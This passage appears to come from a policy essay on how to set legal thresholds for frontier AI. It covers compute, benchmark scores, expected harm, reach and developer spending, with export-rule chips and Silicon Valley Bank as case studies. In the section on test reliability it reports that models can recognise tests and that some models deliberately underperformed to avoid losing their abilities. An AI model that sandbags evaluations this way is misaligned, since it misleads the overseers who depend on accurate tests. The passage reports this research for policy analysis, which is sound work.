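Pautzke and Oliver (1997) recount that the regional fishery council debated how to limit entry for fourteen years before individual fishing quotas took effect in 1995. Each quota holder now had a share of the year's total catch and could take it at any time in the season. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the fishery went from two or three 24-hour openings to a season from March to November. Crews became smaller, and fishermen sold more of the halibut fresh.

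*Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that the number of halibut vessels also fell, from 2,057 to 1,090, and the number of quota holders from 4,829 to 2,772. In 2010 the fleet landed just under 40 million pounds, 99% of the limit. In the final derbies, roughly twice as many boats had landed about 43 million pounds.

According to a paper published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, most of the boats in the halibut derby fished for other species during the rest of the year, so a season of a few days did not prove that Alaska had too many boats. Not every departed boat should therefore be counted as waste that the quotas removed.

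Quotas can also miss part of the catch, because fish that a crew throws back dead do not appear in the landings. *Effects of IFQ Management on Alaska Halibut Fishery* (1999) describes a survey that asked fishermen how much halibut they thought crews had discarded in 1997 without reporting it. Slightly more than half answered "very little", and about a third answered "some" or "a lot". Fishermen who liked the quotas in other respects were much more likely to answer "very little", so the answers partly reflected their opinion of the programme.

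### What Goodhart's law claims

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it the following year. Goodhart's own sentence is more useful to a regulator because it describes only a tendency and identifies the attempt to control as the cause.

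Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise:

- **Regressional:** the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the measure also selects for the difference between them. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall players who cannot play.
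- **Extremal:** pressure pushes people outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation, as when a season shrinks from months to hours.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal moved together without the measure causing the goal, so changing the measure does nothing to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** people who know the measure arrange their conduct to score well on it.

The regressional mechanism is the imperfect fit measured by R-squared, and it occurs even if nobody changes their conduct. A regulator who knows the size of the error can allow for it. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal mechanism as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

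El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak if pushing a measure further becomes useless for the true goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps occur more often.

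A similar point applies to a compute threshold. Suppose developers can choose among a hundred training methods. If capability per counted operation varies by only 20% among them, a developer gains little by searching for the best one, and the threshold still gives a fair idea of how capable a model below it can be. But if one method yields ten times as much capability per operation as the rest, developers will look for it and adopt it, and the average across the hundred methods will no longer describe the models they train.

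A developer might adopt that method to stay outside a law or because it is cheaper. If the developer would not have chosen it without the law, the choice is avoidance, which may be legal, and the regulator can respond by redrawing the definition or asking about the purpose of a design. If the developer would have chosen it anyway, the choice is ordinary innovation. Goodhart's sentence does not strictly cover this case, because no control caused the change. A rule against avoidance would not help, so the regulator has to remeasure the relation between the regulated quantity and the hazard.

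### Chips designed for an export rule

The American export rules for AI chips produced an unusually clear case of avoidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) came from the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. It took effect in October 2022 and was meant to keep chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

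score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion, scores 4,992. The speed of the data link matters because a large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results.

Nvidia then released two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted A100 and H100, except for slower data links and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic. Buyers gain nothing from a slower link, so the rule seems to be the only reason for it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses that designing chips below the limits was legal. But the changes lowered the measured quantity while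 hardly reducing the hazard. The Bureau came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

A year later the Bureau rewrote the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data link altogether and kept the score, under the name total processing performance. It then added a second measure:

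performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A chip that scores 2,000 on an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it needed a licence even though its score was less than half the old limit. For some less advanced chips, exporters to China had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days.

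CSET explains why officials did not simply lower the limit to 1,600. They probably worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, but a limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density indicates how modern a chip is, because newer designs fit more operations into the same area and usually use less energy per operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary that it designed the density threshold "to preempt future workarounds". The rule adds up performance across a whole circuit board, so dividing a chip into smaller pieces on the same board does not lower the total.

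The new rule also depended on whether a company had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. This test is closer to what Kaplow called a standard, since someone has to judge the chip's features and the company's advertising. It is harder to design around than a numerical threshold, but its outcome is also harder to predict.

The revision caught more harmless products. According to CSET, it covered high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips as well as those needed to train the most advanced models. The 2022 rule had applied to China and Macau. The Bureau added 43 countries because it feared that buyers would pass chips on, and it also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they bought the chips. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from many cloud providers outside China, as CSET pointed out at the time, and the Bureau asked for comments on how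 to address this.

Officials also had to consider that buyers could shift purchases to before a rule applied. Some companies had asked for longer notice before new rules took effect, and the Bureau replied that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

Nvidia went on to design for the new limits too. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* lists the H20, L20 and L2 as the best chips the company could export under the rules announced in January 2025, and says they were mainly designed for that purpose. Those rules also limited memory chips by how much data they move per square millimetre. In a little over two years, the regulator had moved from limiting link speed to limiting density and then memory. CSET says the Biden administration expected to revise the rules every year. Each revision probably left less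 room for a near-equivalent chip, but it made the rule longer and brought more ordinary products under it.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

AI developers have also moved from one kind of compute to another, but apparently for commercial reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-number generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to post-training, in which developers refine a model after pre-training.

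Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive by training models to plan and to catch their own mistakes. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute for the same performance, though the estimate rests on limited data and varies with the test. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match one that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

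According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because post-training takes many experiments and a lot of specially collected data, and both are slower and more expensive with a large model. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

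None of these reasons involves regulation. A developer that can save $180 million on one training run has enough reason to make the change without a legal motive, so the change counts as innovation under the test set out above.

Most of the activity was also still counted. The EU's and California's rules both include compute used for reinforcement learning, so they would have added the compute from the $2 million of post-training to the total. The amount of capability gained from each counted operation changed.

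Some of the work went uncounted. Epoch AI says that, with experiments included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. The European Commission does not count research runs that only teach staff better methods. A developer can therefore spend heavily to discover a technique and then train a capable model with a modest amount of counted compute.

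### Learning from another model's answers

A model can also gain ability by training on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This takes less computation than finding the same patterns in raw text, because the answers are clear and mostly correct. A developer can also keep only the best answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a solution.

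In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord uses DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero to explain how far the method can go. The system began with an untrained model. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, and before each move a search program ran the model thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved model made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the model playing without any search had a rating of 3,055, about that of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

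Ord is unsure whether such a cycle would work for language models, since it might stall early or work only in fields like mathematics. If it did, developers would be using inference compute to give the model lasting abilities.

The EU's count covers only part of this, since it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI asks whether that compute should count but doesn't settle the question. Including all of it might make many small models look enormous, but leaving it out ignores what the stronger model contributed to their abilities.

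### Ord's argument about inference compute

Inference compute is further from the count than either of these, because developers and users spend it after training has ended. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

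For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute is far below every threshold for large general-purpose models. The studies behind the rule, from 2021 and 2023, give a range of 0.5 to 1 for the multiplier, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. These studies predate reasoning models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that extra inference did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning made it work much better, so the older estimates may be too low for current models.

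Ord's main caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. When he wrote, in early 2025, the amount of compute that models could use before reaching a plateau was rising quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains also depend on the task, and are largest where a computer can check the answer or a person would need a long time to work it out.

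Cost also limits the shift, though unevenly. When a product has many users, running it takes more compute than training it did. Ord calculates that ten times more training compute then raises the total about threefold, because the larger model costs more to run, while ten times more inference on every answer raises it nearly tenfold. Companies that serve the mass market therefore have a commercial reason to keep using training compute, which counts toward the legal thresholds. But someone with a single valuable question could generate trillions of tokens before the bill approached the cost of training. This matters because the laws are mostly meant to prevent catastrophes, and a few very good answers might be enough to cause one.

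This may explain a disagreement about open models. Ord expects them to become less dangerous if they need expensive inference, since whoever downloads one has to pay for it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that malicious users may turn to open models because extra inference narrows the gap with the best closed ones. Ord's point seems right for large-scale fraud, where the criminal pays for every message, while the warning applies to an attacker looking for one flaw in one bank's software. The same paper adds that the software around a model also matters. An AI agent for cyberattacks does better than its underlying model because it has tools for finding flaws and can test many attacks.

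Adding inference to the legal total would not be simple, because a model's training compute is fixed once training ends, while its inference compute depends on what each user asks and how much they pay. The same model could therefore be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* reports that the literature is converging on training compute as a first screen, with separate rules for inference. It criticizes engineers for proposing ways to verify and monitor inference without saying which rules these would serve, and lawyers for proposing rules without saying how anyone would enforce them.

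Ord also worried that developers could use inference-heavy training to build much stronger models in private, because European oversight began only at deployment. That gap has since narrowed. The Commission expects developers to notify it before they finish a model, and California requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. But a company that never intends to offer a model in the EU may still have no obligations there.

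### Whether the largest runs still mark the frontier

Supporters of thresholds can reply that these shifts change the ranking of models without making compute useless, because new abilities will still appear first in very large runs. There is some evidence that more pre-training still improves models. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, matched or exceeded the trend. The extra compute still helped, though it was a less efficient way to improve the model than post-training.

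Evidence from 2023 to 2025 gives the reply less support. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger but did not clearly beat its rivals.

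The important question for a threshold is whether the best models exceed it, which they can do without being the largest. Transformer says GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase, which puts GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and three times that is 3 × 10²⁵. Many of the best models of those years were therefore probably above the European threshold, but most were below the American one.

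Some strong models may have been below both thresholds. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the DeepSeek model, based on 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The post's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 100 to 200 times higher. The figures for the Chinese models leave out reinforcement learning, which the law would count.

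Epoch AI expected the reply to look better from 2026. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, $2 million of post-training becomes $200 million in eight months, which is no longer a small addition to the bill. Further gains would then require more total compute, which would show up in any count that includes post-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or reinforcement learning tasks.

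OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing the prediction requires a reliable figure for its training compute, and even the figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are third-party estimates. The small number of models known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is not conclusive either, because other leading models could be below the American threshold, or their developers may not publish their compute.

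Whether better models can be trained with less compute matters less for California's law than it would for a rule about single models. A company that has once trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP remains a frontier developer, even if its next, better model takes less. But it has to publish a report only for new models above that threshold, so it could release the better model without a report.

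## Measuring capability, reach or company size instead

Lawmakers could replace training compute with a measure that corresponds more closely to harm, but such a measure is usually available later, more expensive or easier to dispute.

| Quantity | What it tracks | When it is known | How cheaply and reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, loosely | Before training | Cheap, and outsiders can partly check it |
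| General test scores | Capability, fairly closely | After training | Fairly cheap, but tests wear out and developers can score low on purpose |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The hazard itself | After training | Often expensive, and results depend on how hard the testers try |
| Effective compute | Capability, better than raw compute | Before training, as a forecast | Depends on the developer's trade secrets |
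| Reach | Exposure | After release | Cheap for hosted models, very hard for downloadable ones |
| Research spending | The means to build advanced models | Before training | From company accounts, which leave room for judgement |

### Building a capability score

A capability threshold is based on what a model does in tests. The preamble to the EU AI Act calls for benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to supplement the compute threshold. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a method for doing this. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's score.

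The regulator starts by choosing benchmarks. They should be widely accepted, cover different general skills and still leave the best models room to improve. Companies need public access to them to test their own models. As a rough limit, running a benchmark should take no more than $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's time.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six benchmarks and work through an example with four of them, using results from 33 models:

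- MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Mertens and colleagues also used
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks

The regulator then puts the results on a common scale. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score from each model's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. If the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, a model that scores 70 gets +1. On a harder benchmark with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, a model needs 60 to get +1.

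The regulator then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scaled scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is called the first component, and it can serve as a measure of general capability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so with two positively correlated benchmarks, each weight is about 0.71. A model with a scaled score of +1 on both benchmarks then has a first component of about 1.41.

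In the example with four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the models. Converted back to the original test results, written as fractions from 0 to 1, it is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 before the weights are rounded.

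Finally, the regulator sets the threshold at the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration, and nine of the 33 models scored at least as high. They treat the actual choice as a matter of law and policy for the enforcement authority. By July 2025 they thought a stronger model would be more realistic.

The four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way as the statistical method. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which would be easier to explain to the public.

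To save money, they would also test in stages. In their example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Neither does one that passes but then scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH. Only the remaining models go through the expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

### Where test scores and compute disagree

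In the example, compute and capability thresholds can sort the same models differently. By the usual formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the European threshold, but its score of 0.52 is well below GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, and scored 1.83. Qwen2.5 72B was also below the compute threshold and above the capability threshold.

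These scores are rough, because Hobbhahn and colleagues meant only to show that the method was feasible. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A regulator who relied on this ranking would have exempted it. The data also give Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73% on the hardest mathematics problems and GPT-4o only 48%, which is almost certainly an error.

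Apart from such failures, the ranking is stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the results, typically of about five percentage points, the agreement between the old and new rankings implied that only 23 of the 528 pairs of models had changed places. But small errors can still change which side of a threshold a nearby model falls on. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, and would have matched it with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198.

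### Why test results are hard to rely on

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. That may be too late, because they suspected that by May 2025 HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. In their data, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on the hardest MATH problems. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly may never get within a point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases.

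They recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold score and the testing instructions every six months. Changing the benchmarks changes the scale, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and could not directly compare new scores with old ones. If the threshold score rises with the most advanced models, it has the same drawback as a frontier-relative compute threshold, because it exempts models that have not become less capable.

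Developers could also make a model score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, and would use the regulator's results if they were better than the company's when the regulator followed the company's stated methods. They also expect low scores to lose a company customers. This probably works for general benchmarks, which companies use in their advertising, but a company won't lose many customers because its model is bad at designing pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if dangerous abilities trigger a law, developers will have a reason not to look for them.

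A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if its developer is honest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will hide an ability, but the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found in 2024 that some models did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove the models' abilities. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, since a model can fail deliberately but can rarely solve hard problems without the ability to do so.

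Test results also arrive too late for duties that apply during training, which is when abilities are hardest to establish, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. Testing unfinished versions would help, but results from halfway through training may be a poor guide to the final model's abilities. A law based only on capability would therefore need another trigger for security requirements during training.

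### Setting the line by expected harm

A model with mediocre general scores can still be dangerous, so Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining general benchmarks with tests for particular harms, such as help with cyberattacks. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation are at an early stage. To limit the cost, he would reserve the most rigorous tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses.

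AI companies already have their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes tasks the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much severe harm the model would add, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks and then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

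In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

To estimate the harm a model adds, analysts calculate the total harm with and without the model and take the difference. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $500,000 of harm, for a total of $100 million. If the model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4%, the total rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million of harm.

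They then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers. If only vetted customers could use the model and the multiplier were 0.1, an added harm of $200 million would become $20 million. For a model that anyone can download and modify, the multiplier can be above 1. Training compute is the same however the developer releases the model.

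The probability of success is the hardest part to estimate. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that was relevant to real attacks, repeatable by others and not saturated. They rejected one common cybersecurity benchmark because the best models already scored about 93%. They chose a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. None of the earlier models they list had completed it.

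Their lowest threshold is therefore a completion rate above zero, with the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens fixed in advance. The budget matters because performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model judged safe after testing on a small budget could still complete the attack for someone who pays for more tokens.

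Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky success does not trigger the threshold. This provides no protection with the kind of interval they use, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. Whether a model triggers the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

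Their dollar figures are even less certain. They calculate that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That implies a public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are the researchers' own judgements. The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's law, where it refers to a single incident rather than a year of attacks.

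Anterola and colleagues justify their threshold by the change from no completed attacks to some, not by these figures. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. Regulators ultimately want to know the expected harm, but for now estimating it is more useful for showing which facts are missing than for setting a legal limit.

### Effective compute

Effective compute tries to keep the early availability of training compute while allowing for better methods:

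effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year

If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ FLOP used three years after the reference year count as 2.7 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ effective FLOP would then correspond to roughly the same capability each year without any change to the law. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted effective compute as a measure for deciding when to repeat their safety tests. Anthropic promised new tests after each fourfold increase, and OpenAI after each twofold increase.

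A company can do this because it knows its own methods. A regulator could apply an average rate of improvement to every developer, but this would amount to lowering the ordinary threshold by a formula each year. It would also treat efficient and wasteful developers alike, and Mertens and colleagues found that the gap between them can be very large.

The alternative is to measure each model's efficiency by working out how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach the same result. This is a capability test with the score expressed in FLOP, so it has the same weaknesses as the underlying test. Its one advantage over an ordinary test is that a developer can forecast the score before the main run by trying its methods on small models. But an outsider could check this forecast only with access to the developer's most valuable secrets, and gains at small scale do not always carry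 over to large models.

Reasoning models make it harder to convert FLOP into effective compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who compared the gain from letting a model think before it answers to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Taken literally, that would turn 10²⁴ FLOP into 10²⁹. The figure would be much lower for a task on which extra thinking does not help, so a model's effective compute can vary by task.

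### Counting users

Reach is how many people or businesses use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the capability study, defines it as the number of people who interact with the model directly. Its main concern is bias. A slanted answer on a political question that changes the mind of one user in a thousand affects 10 people if the model has 10,000 users and 100,000 if it has 100 million. The model does not have to be advanced to have this effect.

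Reach measures exposure, as the tonnage bands for chemicals do. Röttger and colleagues do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think it is almost certainly causing harm already. A threshold based on reach therefore covers different models from one based on capability, and calls for different duties. For a popular chatbot of modest ability, a test for political bias makes sense, but elaborate protection against theft may not.

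EU researchers have proposed that larger AI providers report how many people use their models each month, whether through the provider's own apps or through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, most companies already track these figures. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while models with millions could face more oversight. The EU's Digital Services Act set a precedent by placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

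A social network's users are easier to count than an AI model's. One API account might belong to a single programmer or to a bank whose chatbot serves a million customers. When people download an open model, its developer may not know how many of them use it. The AI Act's presumption at 10,000 registered business users avoids some of these problems, but it counts businesses instead of people. A model built into one messaging app with 100 million users could fall far short of that threshold.

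A user count also doesn't reflect how a model is used. Röttger and colleagues leave out models used in hospitals or power grids, where serious harm could occur even with few users.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of its models. Their sample law applies to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, or count only spending on compute. Either way, the company knows it is covered before it trains anything.

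They argue that many dangers do not come from a single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. A company might own a powerful agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

A rule for models also has to define when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain models, so requiring a report for every small change would be unworkable. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models, and also before any major step it took between those reports. They compare this with American financial law, which regulates banks as companies because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky.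 Regulators can approve medicines one product at a time because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Dean Ball gave another reason to measure company size instead of compute in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). Developers try to use less compute whatever the law requires, because it is a cost, whereas companies generally want to grow. The argument works better for revenue than for research spending, which is also a cost. Still, research spending would have included the experiments behind GPT-5, which the model's training compute left out.

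An article in Lawfare says the US executive branch is actively considering a self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on those in finance. Its rules would bind all frontier developers.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few leading developers, such a split would be easy to spot. This seems right for subsidiaries, but it is less clear what would happen if two independent companies each spent $600 million on a joint model.

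A more serious objection is that small companies can build important models. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. They cite DeepSeek as an example and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by such measures. These measures can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids the second problem but not the first.

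Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if many developers behind the frontier could build highly dangerous models. They have no good answer for that situation, although they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, whose models would be the first to show new dangers.

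### Bank size and Silicon Valley Bank

American banking law shows how a size threshold can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve put most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion in the least strict of four regulatory categories.

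Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Most of its customers were technology companies and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Its assets were more than four times the old threshold but below the new one.

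That April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to manage basic risks, but also faulted the rules and the supervisors.

The review found that the earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could quickly turn into cash. By its estimate, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have warned supervisors. The bank would also have faced stress tests sooner. Under the rules in force, its first Federal Reserve test was not due until 2024, partly because the rules measured size by average assets over several quarters and then gave growing banks time to prepare.

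The review found that supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and were too slow to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The review linked this to the rules, finding that a policy of lighter regulation after 2018 had also made supervisors less assertive and led them to gather more evidence before acting.

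Barr thought stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient, which seems fair. The official stress tests of the time mostly assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test could have missed the bank's main weakness. A bank above the threshold might also have failed if its supervisors had been equally slow.

Total assets were a poor proxy for the chance of failure because they did not show how many deposits were uninsured or how much a bank would lose if interest rates rose. They were also a poor guide to the consequences of failure. The bank was below the threshold meant to identify banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, but two days after it closed, the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

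A spending threshold for AI developers would miss similar risks, since spending $1 billion on research doesn't show how well a company guards its models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's version handles fast growth better than the banking rules did, because it counts planned spending as well as past spending.

### Combining tests with "and" or "or"

A law can use several measures at once. If it requires a developer to meet both of two tests, it covers fewer developers than either test alone. If meeting one is enough, it covers more. Suppose there are 10 hazardous developers and 90 harmless ones, and that each test catches 80% of the hazardous and 10% of the harmless. If the two tests make their errors independently, the average results are:

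| Rule | Hazardous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
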